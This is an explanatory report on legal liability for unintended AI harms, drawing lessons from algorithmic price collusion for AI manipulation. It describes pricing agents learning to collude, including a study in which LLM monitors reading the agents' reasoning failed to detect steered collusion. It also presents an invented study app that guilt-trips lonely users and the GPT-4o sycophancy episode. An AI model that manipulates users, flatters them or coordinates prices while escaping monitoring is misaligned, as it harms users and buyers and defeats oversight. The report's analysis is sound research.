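# Legal responsibility for AI manipulation that no developer intended: lessons from algorithmic collusion

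## Background: learned price coordination and learned manipulation

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software keeps rivals' prices above the competitive level. The hardest cases involve no agreement between the firms that run the software. AI manipulation is influence by an AI system on a person's choices that bypasses that person's judgement, though scholars dispute whether the word implies intent. The two fall under different bodies of law, but in both, a company sets a system to raise a number, such as profit or minutes of use, and the system finds a harmful way to do so that nobody at the company chose. This is a problem for courts and regulators, who are used to assigning responsibility by looking for a person who meant the harm.

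The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in *AI and collusion* (2026) that advanced AI systems with the objective of maximising profit may learn to coordinate "even without human intent to collude". The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three basic ways in which groups of interacting AI systems fail, and calls for work on who should be liable for harms that no single system caused.

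### Optimisation and emergent behaviour

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, distinguishes machine learning from older software, in which a person writes the recipe and the computer applies it to data. In machine learning, a person supplies the data and the goal, and the computer works out the recipe. The goal is a formula, called the objective function, that gives every attempt a score. Optimisation means adjusting a system, usually automatically, to raise that score.

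Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system takes an action and receives a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the system's internal settings to make actions followed by a high reward more likely in similar situations. This cycle often repeats millions of times. Training normally aims to maximize the total reward over time, so a system can learn to accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later. This matters for pricing because a seller may have to pass up sales today to keep prices high next week.

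Emergent behaviour is conduct that a system acquires through optimisation and that nobody specified or asked for. Hilbert gives the example of an agent that DeepMind trained on Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen and the goal of maximising its cumulative reward. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the agent learned to bore a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and cleared the bricks from there. No programmer had written in this strategy.

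The tunnel was harmless, but problems arise when the measured goal leaves out something people care about. Hilbert cites a tool for allocating extra medical care in the United States. Its designers used patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for their health needs. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same access to care, although no designer intended this.

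Emergent behavior can still be foreseeable. An engineer may know that systems trained in this way learn tricks without being able to predict which particular trick a system will learn. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose manufacturer chooses the odds but not any single roll.

### Degrees of fault, and who brings the case

The mental state a law requires determines how much it matters that a company chose only the odds. The lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists four such states, following the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Each can be illustrated with an example from driving.

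A person acts purposely when he "consciously desires" the result. The Supreme Court gives the example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. A person acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on acts knowingly, even if he would have preferred an empty road. A person is reckless when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards. Speeding through a crowded area can be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below one half. A person is negligent when he fails to notice such a risk but should have, as when he reverses out of a driveway without looking or considering that a child might be behind the car. Criminal negligence also requires a gross deviation from accepted standards, while a civil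 suit for compensation generally requires only that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm.

Strict liability requires neither a guilty mind nor carelessness. It applies to certain activities and products, and Raritan Valley Community College's *Introduction to Tort Law* notes that it holds even where the defendant took precautions. The traditional example is the keeper of a wild animal, who is liable if a tiger gets past a sound fence and mauls a passer-by. An effect-based rule is related but broader. A company breaks it if its conduct has, or is likely to have, a prohibited effect, whatever anyone intended.

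*Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes inferring a company's state of mind from the goals it engineers into its systems, distinguishes narrow goals from broad ones. A system built to promote copyright infringement is evidence of intent to infringe. A broad goal such as maximising user engagement at all costs, which foreseeably leads to harmful or addictive content, might instead point to recklessness or negligence. The company's culpability would then depend largely on what it could foresee, and when.

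In tort law, the civil law of wrongs, AI systems are objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likens them to dogs, which can injure people but cannot owe damages. A claim must therefore be brought against a person or a company. Hilbert thinks there is always someone to sue, because some human chose the goal, the training data and the setting in which the system runs. That argument is persuasive for identifying possible defendants, but it settles less about fault. Wanting more profit or more use is ordinary business, and a court must still decide how blameworthy it was to pursue those aims in this way.

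The answer also depends on whether a public authority or a private plaintiff brings the case. A public authority investigates a company to stop or punish a breach. Compensating victims is traditionally left to civil liability and private suits, according to Competition Policy International (2019). US antitrust (competition) law shows how much the two kinds of enforcement can differ. According to the United States' submission to the OECD, *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015), a company convicted of running a cartel faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. To encourage private suits, Congress lets plaintiffs recover three times their loss plus lawyers' fees. Private plaintiffs filed 844 federal antitrust cases in 2014.

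Some statutes allow only one of these routes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares civil antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice and also polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to its guide to antitrust enforcement, individuals and businesses cannot sue under the FTC Act. A person harmed by a company's violation of the Act can complain to the agency, which decides whether to act.

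### Two petrol stations

Tacit collusion is the oldest example of a harm that these rules handle badly. Rivals keep prices supracompetitive, or above the level that independent competition would produce, by reacting to one another without communication or agreement. *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (Page, 2017) notes that the usual illustration is two petrol stations on opposite corners of a remote junction, where each owner can see the other's posted prices.

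Suppose that when both stations take a margin of 5 cents a gallon, each sells 1,000 gallons a day and earns $50. The first owner then raises the price by 10 cents, and the second sees the new sign and does the same. Drivers buy a little less, so each station now sells 900 gallons a day, but it earns $135 because its margin is 15 cents.

Either owner could now undercut the other by a cent, take nearly all the customers and earn about $252 in a day, a gain of $117. But the rival can see the new price too. If the rival returns to the old price the next morning and the first station has to follow, both earn $50 a day again, $85 less than if neither had cut. By the third day, the station that cut its price is worse off overall. If the rival responds within the hour, the cut gains only about $5 before the losses begin. So both owners keep the current price without having communicated.

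Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, uses two neighbouring fuel stations to illustrate what American antitrust law forbids. The law does not forbid one station from following the other's price increase, but the owners can be prosecuted if they agree to raise prices together. The price and the loss to drivers may be the same in both cases.

A case close to the textbook one reached a federal appeals court in 2011. Residents of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts with nine petrol stations, sued station owners for fixing prices. Petrol there cost over 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod, and transport explained only 21 cents of the difference, according to figures in *First Circuit Finds Claims of Gasoline Price Fixing on Martha's Vineyard*, a note on the case by the law firm Constantine Cannon. The owners replied that each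 was rationally taking account of its competitors' likely responses and would be foolish not to. They won because US price-fixing law requires an agreement, roughly a meeting of minds, and the residents' evidence fitted lawful parallel pricing just as well.

Judges allow such prices for practical reasons, according to Page, and do not claim that they benefit consumers. A rational seller with few rivals cannot help anticipating their reactions, and a court cannot sensibly order a gas station to ignore the price posted across the road when it sets its own.

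Pricing software can read a rival's price and respond within seconds, which leaves almost no reward for undercutting. And if the software learns from profit by trial and error, as pricing programs in simulations have done, the owners may not know that any coordination is happening, whereas the island's station owners understood their own strategy.

### The study app example

The following invented case illustrates the manipulation problem. Firm A supplies a base model, a general-purpose language model that other companies can adapt. Firm B turns it into a study app and tunes it (trains it further) on users' thumbs-up ratings and minutes of use. The app learns to tell users who mention loneliness that it will be hurt if they leave. Of its 100,000 users, about 2,000 stay much longer as a result, and some of them come to harm. No document or instruction at either firm specified this behaviour.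 Someone reports it in a support ticket in month 3, but Firm B does not act until month 6.

The app learns by the same steps as in the Atari game. Its replies vary, so when a lonely user is about to log off, some say goodbye and others happen to express sadness at the parting. Users who get the sad reply stay longer on average, and a few tap the thumbs-up. An extra minute adds the same amount to the score whether the user spends it on algebra or stays out of guilt, so training makes sad replies more likely wherever loneliness comes up.

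A milder version appeared in a real product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes the result as a system that had learned to optimise for pleasing the customer immediately. OpenAI called its diagnosis early and blamed several changes in combination, so the episode is stronger evidence that approval ratings can contribute to such behaviour than that they produce it alone.

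In the invented case, Firm A is the developer, which builds and trains the model. Firm B is the deployer, which puts the model to use with customers, but it has also done some of the developer's work by tuning the model. The dates matter because the ladder of fault depends on what people knew. Nobody at Firm B had noticed anything before month 3. After that somebody had a ticket, though whether one ticket amounts to a company's knowledge is a separate question.

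The app differs from the petrol stations in two ways that will affect which rules fit. First, tacit collusion takes at least two firms, so a lawyer can ask whether they agreed, but the app acts on a user and has no rival to agree with. Second, a supracompetitive price harms every buyer in the market, whereas the app's messages change the behaviour of one user in fifty. If each of those 2,000 people stayed an extra hour a day, average use across all 100,000 would rise by little more than a minute. A manager who watches the average could easily miss that, but the training process would still detect the effect because it scores each conversation separately.

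Who is legally responsible when an AI system learns to harm people while optimizing a metric that a company chose for ordinary business reasons, and does liability require that someone intended the harm? How much of what competition lawyers have worked out about software that learns to keep prices high also applies to software that learns to manipulate people?

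## Evidence that pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Economists have let pricing programs compete in simulated markets to test whether software can keep prices high without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known of these experiments, in which two programs set prices against each other hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. They learned to charge well above the competitive level and to punish each other's price cuts.

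### How two programs learn to punish a price cut

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each program keeps a table with a row for each situation it may face and a column for each price it can charge. In this experiment, each program could choose from 15 prices and stored only the prices it and its rival had charged in the previous period. The table therefore had 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell contains an estimate of the total profit, now and later, that will follow from charging that price in that situation.

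After each period the program updates one cell by this rule:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how far a single experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor, δ, determines how much future profit counts today. Calvano and colleagues mostly used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. In each period, a program either charges the price with the highest value in the current row or tries one at random. It almost always picks at random at the start, and does so less and less often as time passes.

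A hypothetical example shows why a program might stop cutting its price. Suppose two programs both charge a high price and earn 5 each per period. At a discount factor of 0.95, earning 5 forever is worth 100. One program then happens to try a lower price, takes customers from its rival and earns 8. If it counted only current profit, it would keep cutting, but it also counts the value of the situation that follows, which depends on the rival's response. If the rival responds with a low price, the best the first program can expect from then on might be worth 93. The cut is then worth 8 + 0.95 × 93 = 96.35, which is less than 100. With repeated trials, the value in the cell for cutting falls towards 96.35 and the program returns to the high price.

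The rival learns its response in the same way. After a price cut, it has sometimes kept its own price high and sometimes lowered it, and lowering it earns more if the other program's price is still low. When both prices are low, random trials of higher prices can lead back to profitable high prices, so the cells for those increases gain value too. This account is simplified, and the strategies the programs finally learned varied with the history of each pair.

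To check that the programs had learned such a pattern, Calvano and colleagues waited until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first program also priced low in the same period as its rival's response, just above the rival. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average, and across all sessions such cuts were unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

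To identify collusion, economists look for a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile for each seller to keep its price up. They do not treat high prices alone as proof. Calvano and colleagues ran pricing programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, and programs that gave little weight to future profit. Both kinds priced close to the competitive level.

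### Measuring the profit gain

To compare experiments, researchers need a scale that runs from competition to monopoly. Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit here is what each firm earns when both choose the price that maximises their own profit for a single period, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what each earns when one owner sets both prices to maximise their joint profit. If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 150 and each firm earns 140, the profit gain is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The firms have captured 80% of the extra profit from perfect collusion, although their profits are only 40% above the competitive level.

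The two programs reached profit gains between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. In the setting the researchers analysed most closely, the gain was 0.85, falling to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Random swings in demand lowered the gain to between 0.70 and 0.80, and differences in the sellers' costs also reduced it without eliminating it. The researchers presented the result as a proof of concept for a simple algorithm, and others soon questioned how far it applied to real firms.

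### Doubts about the early simulations

The most practical doubt was that the programs learned too slowly. At a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If a period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, and the firm would be charging partly random prices for much of that time. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites work by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, among others, to argue that competitors could also exploit such a program.

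Calvano and colleagues replied that prices started to rise long before learning was complete, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them. When they tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

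Another doubt was whether the high prices reflected a strategy. A program may charge too much because it has not learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues suspected this of the programs in a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, where programs without memory restricted output even more than programs that could remember and punish. Fish and colleagues report that later work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that Q-learning programs can behave quite differently if they are given the information that demand falls as prices rise. If such a basic fact changes the outcome, some of the high prices in these simulations may come from ignorance. Such prices might not last in a real market, because a firm would have good reason to replace a program that kept missing profitable price cuts.

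The 2020 experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. In about half the sessions at the main setting, each program's final strategy was the best reply to the other's, and on average a program lost only 0.2% of its possible profit by falling short of the best reply. A program therefore had little left to gain by cutting prices, given what its rival had learned. Better-informed programs might still have settled on different prices in the first place.

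In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) reviewed this literature from a computer science perspective and thought it was probably too early to adapt antitrust law to self-learning algorithms. The simulated markets were simple enough for simple algorithms to succeed, and left out many problems that engineers face in practice. Dorner cited the economist Ulrich Schwalbe, who in 2018 did not consider algorithmic collusion a particularly relevant concern, and the French and German competition authorities, who expressed similar doubts in 2019. But Dorner also saw no fundamental barrier to algorithms learning to cooperate, and expected the situation to change as AI improved.

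### Language models set prices without a long training period

Large language models removed the training problem, since a firm can give one a written instruction and let it set prices the same day. Fish and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, using essentially the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues. Two agents, each acting for one firm, set prices for 300 periods. Each saw its own costs, sales and profits, both firms' past prices, and its own notes from the previous period. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer, and gave them no way to exchange messages.

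The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions affected how high those prices went. Both versions of the prompt asked for maximum long-run profit and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. With an added instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, the firms earned close to monopoly profits. With an added statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more of the product, the average price was 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and the profit gain was about 0.55.

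A shopkeeper could write either prompt without thinking about collusion. The wording seems to have changed what the agents emphasised, since those with the profitability prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars and responded more strongly to their rival's price changes. The hint about demand did not cause the difference in results, because agents with either prompt said, when asked, that undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and they did so in all 20 trials.

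Fish and colleagues then tested whether these written concerns affected prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again from that point. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. Concern about price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices, but an investigator reading the notes might have missed it, because only 239 of some 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war.

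In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the profitability prompt. They found an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 0.43. Profits were lower than the near-monopoly profits GPT-4 earned with this prompt, but still well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

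### Instructions not to collude

If harmless wording can raise prices, a firm might respond by telling its agent not to collude. *Position* (2026), a conference paper that calls for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, tested such instructions on a small open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Two copies started near the competitive price and played for 300 periods, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

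When agents were told only to maximize profit, the average price was 1.67 and the profit gain was 0.44. This supports the earlier finding that agents can coordinate when their instructions show no intent to do so. The results of forbidding collusion are harder to interpret. The average price rose to 1.90, but the profit gain fell to 0.19 (±0.28). When the prompt also included Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, the price rose to 2.07, above the monopoly level, and the profit gain was close to zero.

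Buyers paid more in these runs, but the sellers did not clearly benefit, which fits confused pricing better than successful collusion. *Position* attributes the result to less rational behaviour and reports that the more capable GPT-5.4 followed instructions not to collude better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents collude when told not to, but it does show that a firm cannot assume that writing "do not collude" in the prompt will make its prices competitive.

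The same researchers tested whether an agent's written reasoning would reveal that it was colluding. They adjusted the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each word, to push its pricing towards competition or collusion. The profit gain moved from 0.01 to 0.78. Yet a language model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout. Six other models did no better at detecting the change.

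This is compatible with the finding by Fish and colleagues that written plans influence prices, because an agent's text can affect its behaviour without being a complete record of what drives it. A pricing agent's written reasoning is therefore less useful to a court looking for intent than it first appears, whether as evidence for or against the firm.

### What happens when the sellers differ

Most of these experiments matched identical or nearly identical programs, which may make coordination easier than it would be between real competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed one characteristic of the sellers at a time. Their agents also used DeepSeek reasoning models. They measured how far prices rose above the competitive level, so their percentages are not comparable with the profit gains above.

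| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program with a fixed strategy | 2% |
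| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The example of the two petrol stations explains much of this. A short-sighted seller cares less about later retaliation, so it has more reason to cut its price now. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when the rival has cut them, so it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate. Language models paired with Q-learning programs failed to sustain coordination within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues say this happened because the Q-learning program could not interpret the pricing patterns that the language model used to try to establish coordination.

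The effect of patience, however, depends on how a firm expresses it. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices barely changed. Keppo and colleagues instead set the period over which each agent was to maximise profit, and this had a large effect. A general preference for early profit may be too vague to make a model act as if the future did not matter.

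Prices sometimes stayed high even when sellers differed. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger tended to lead on price and the smaller followed, and prices were almost as high as between models of equal size. Fish and colleagues likewise found prices above the competitive level when the two firms used different prompts. The most worrying case is therefore a market with two or three sellers that use similar software, have similar data and plan over similar periods. This could easily arise if competitors bought their pricing tools from the same supplier.

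### Evidence from German petrol stations

Real markets are harder to study because firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software for stations became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes in a station's pricing pattern. For example, a station that suddenly starts changing its prices far more often has probably changed how it sets them. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the inference, although some stations may still be misclassified.

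Stations also do not adopt software at random. An owner might buy it because local competition is already changing, and a simple comparison would then credit the software with effects it did not cause. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations, because a decision for a whole chain is less likely to reflect conditions around any one station.

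Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing algorithms raised gas stations' margins, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the published study, they estimated a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations had adopted.

Better pricing alone does not easily explain this pattern. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand more accurately, it should also have raised them at stations without competitors and at stations whose competitors had not adopted it. The results suggest instead that the software weakened competition between stations that used it.

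They do not show how it did so, because Assad and colleagues observed prices but could not inspect the programs. In a July 2020 draft, they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms. The software might have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations, or it might have followed rules that its designers wrote. A common supplier is another possibility. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, and competitors that use the same product may end up with similar prices without each program learning to coordinate by itself.

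Other field evidence is less specific. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could software that is better at finding what customers will pay. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

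Simulations have shown that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to, at least in markets with a few similar sellers. In real markets, the German study provides good evidence that margins rise when all local rivals adopt pricing software, but it does not show whether any of those programs learned to collude on its own.

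## Agreement, and how courts apply it to pricing software

Under US price-fixing law, a judge would ask whether the firms in these experiments had agreed on anything. High prices would not be enough to prove that they had, even if the firms' software kept prices high by punishing every discount.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Judges read all three terms as requiring an agreement between separate parties. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed the usual definitions of an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Competitors can reach such an agreement without writing it down, and a plaintiff can prove it with circumstantial evidence.

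How strictly a court treats an agreement depends on who made it. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, an earlier appeals ruling on the same software, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) explained that price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not ask what it did to the market or what the parties intended. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition in a particular market against any benefits.

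In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a supplier (the hub) deals with each of several competitors (the spokes), and the competitors also agree among themselves. Lawyers call the agreement among competitors the rim. Without it, the competitors only share a supplier.

European law requires less. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements, and so does the UK's Competition Act 1998. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), it added that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact that is meant to influence a competitor's conduct or that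 reveals their own plans. Under later cases, the contact must also lead to some conduct on the market, but courts presume that it did if a firm keeps trading after learning a rival's plans.

Suppose a hotel owner tells two rivals over dinner that she will raise her rates by 10% in June. They say nothing and go on setting their own prices. Under EU law all three have probably taken part in a concerted practice, because the rivals now know her pricing plans, which competitors should be uncertain about. An American court would treat the dinner as evidence and ask whether it shows that the rivals had committed to following her increase.

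### Why parallel prices alone are lawful

Neither system punishes a petrol station for matching the price of the station across the road. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about a price war between cigarette makers, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which a few firms come to share monopoly power. It also doubted that the process works well, since firms that cannot talk must rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". There is less reason for that doubt when firms use fast pricing software.

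In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court applied the same idea to the start of a lawsuit. Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories, and relied mainly on the fact that each had done so. The Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy are not enough. A plaintiff must meet this test before discovery, when the other side hands over documents and data. A customer who suspects collusion through a pricing program must therefore describe a plausible agreement before seeing how the program works.

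The leading European case, *Wood Pulp* (1993), concerned producers who announced their prices each quarter and tended to announce the same ones. The European Commission had fined them for concerted practices. The Court of Justice annulled most of the decision, holding that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Economists appointed by the court had found that the market itself could plausibly explain the parallel prices, because there were few large sellers, buyers wanted prices in advance, and news of each announcement spread quickly.

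American courts look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than parallel conduct alone would. The Third Circuit lists a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two are weak evidence when there are few sellers, since the two petrol stations would show both without any agreement, so evidence of communication often decides these cases.

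The station owners on Martha's Vineyard knowingly kept their prices up and still won, because nobody could show any contact or commitment between them. Competitors who do agree on a price break the law even if they sincerely think it fair, although a criminal conviction also requires proof of intent. Whether there was an agreement is therefore a separate question from whether there was intent. Software that learns to coordinate by itself may involve neither, but its owners are protected under Section 1 because there is no agreement.

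In the study app example, only intent is missing. Firm A and Firm B have a contract that a court could easily find. But they are not rivals, and the contract does not limit how study apps compete, so proving that they agreed would not help a lonely user who stayed online out of guilt.

### Four ways software can coordinate prices

In *Virtual Competition* (2016), the competition law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke describe four scenarios of algorithmic collusion. In one, *messenger*, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In another, *hub and spoke*, competitors rely on the same supplier's algorithm, which can align their prices.

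In the *predictable agent* scenario, each firm separately adopts software that reacts to rivals in an obvious way, for example by matching every discount immediately. The firm's managers expect rivals to do the same and to learn that discounts are pointless. In the *digital eye* scenario, each firm gives a self-learning system a goal such as maximising profit, and the system learns to coordinate on its own, as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did.

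Each of these scenarios is further from a human agreement than the one before. In a predictable agent case, an investigator might find a memo in which a manager hopes that instant price matching will discourage discounts. The memo would prove a motive, but it would show only one company's plan. In a digital eye case, there may be no memo. Nearly all the litigation so far has involved the messenger and hub scenarios.

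### Poster sellers and a travel website

The messenger cases, in which software carried out an agreement between people, were easy. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, a former executive of an online seller of posters and framed art, with fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and his competitors had agreed to coordinate their prices, and he wrote code to make his company's software set prices accordingly. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

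In 2016 the CMA reached a similar conclusion about two British sellers, Trod and GB eye, which had agreed not to undercut each other's prices for posters and frames on Amazon's UK site. It fined Trod £163,371, while GB eye received immunity for reporting the cartel. Ordinary repricing programs would have kept undercutting each other across the sellers' large catalogue, so the sellers had to configure theirs not to. But they would have broken the law just as clearly by typing in each price, because their liability did not depend on how the programs worked.

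*Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian case decided by the EU's Court of Justice, was harder because the firms had apparently said nothing. Eturas ran an online booking system for travel agencies. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system announcing that online discounts would be capped at 3%. The administrator then changed the software to reduce larger discounts automatically. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies.

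The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. A national court could presume knowledge if other evidence supported that conclusion, provided the agency had a fair chance to rebut the presumption. An agency that knew of the cap and stayed silent could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. It could avoid that presumption by objecting to Eturas, reporting the plan to the authorities, or showing that it had systematically given discounts above the cap.

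The travel agencies did not need to speak to one another, because each could see that the others had received the same proposal and were subject to the same cap. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices at other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the court inferred an agreement among them, since each knew that the plan needed the others to take part. The American inference still depends on what the firms did after receiving the proposal, while the European presumption can arise from a firm's silence.

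### RealPage and landlords' private data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment building owners and managers. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, they alleged that the software set rents using sensitive, nonpublic information that competing landlords had shared. They also alleged that some features limited rent reductions, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged such information.

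In a separate case brought by renters, a federal judge in Tennessee had refused to dismiss the claims in 2023. The landlords argued that they had merely signed separate licences with RealPage. Kully and Kadoura (2026) explain in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* that the judge found the strongest evidence of an agreement in the landlords' data sharing. Each landlord gave RealPage its private information knowing that RealPage would require the same from competitors and use it all to recommend rents. A landlord who gave such information to a rival's adviser and got nothing back would be helping the rival compete. The exchange makes more sense if everyone takes part, so it can be evidence of an agreement even if the landlords never spoke to each other.

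The federal case ended in a settlement, and Real Estate News (2025) lists its main terms. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information to determine rents, and may not train its models on data from active leases. Its models may not cover an area smaller than a state, which makes it harder to tailor a recommendation to a few neighbouring buildings. It must also remove or redesign features that limit price decreases, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and avoid discussing market trends based on nonpublic data. RealPage can still sell software that recommends rents, and publicly advertised rents remain largely available to it.

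A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage paid no damages to the federal government, and it consented to the judgment without a trial or any admission (Justice Department, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). The states are still pursuing their own claims and have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes those claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

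The renters' case has also produced settlements. In November 2026, Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court had approved them. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements may change how landlords buy software, but they set no precedent on whether using the software was an agreement.

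### Las Vegas: separate licences for the same software

The first appeals ruling on pricing software reached the opposite result. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several casino-hotels and Cendyn, which licensed the hotels a program called GuestRev. The hotels gave it their own prices and occupancy, and it recommended room rates at least once a day. The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. The trial court dismissed that claim, and the guests abandoned it on appeal.

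The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that each hotel's licence was itself an agreement, and that the licences together had raised prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument. Judge Bea accepted that a licence is an agreement, but found that these licences did not restrain competition in hotel rooms. They required Cendyn to provide software and the hotels to pay for it, but did not require any hotel to accept a recommended price or refuse other software.

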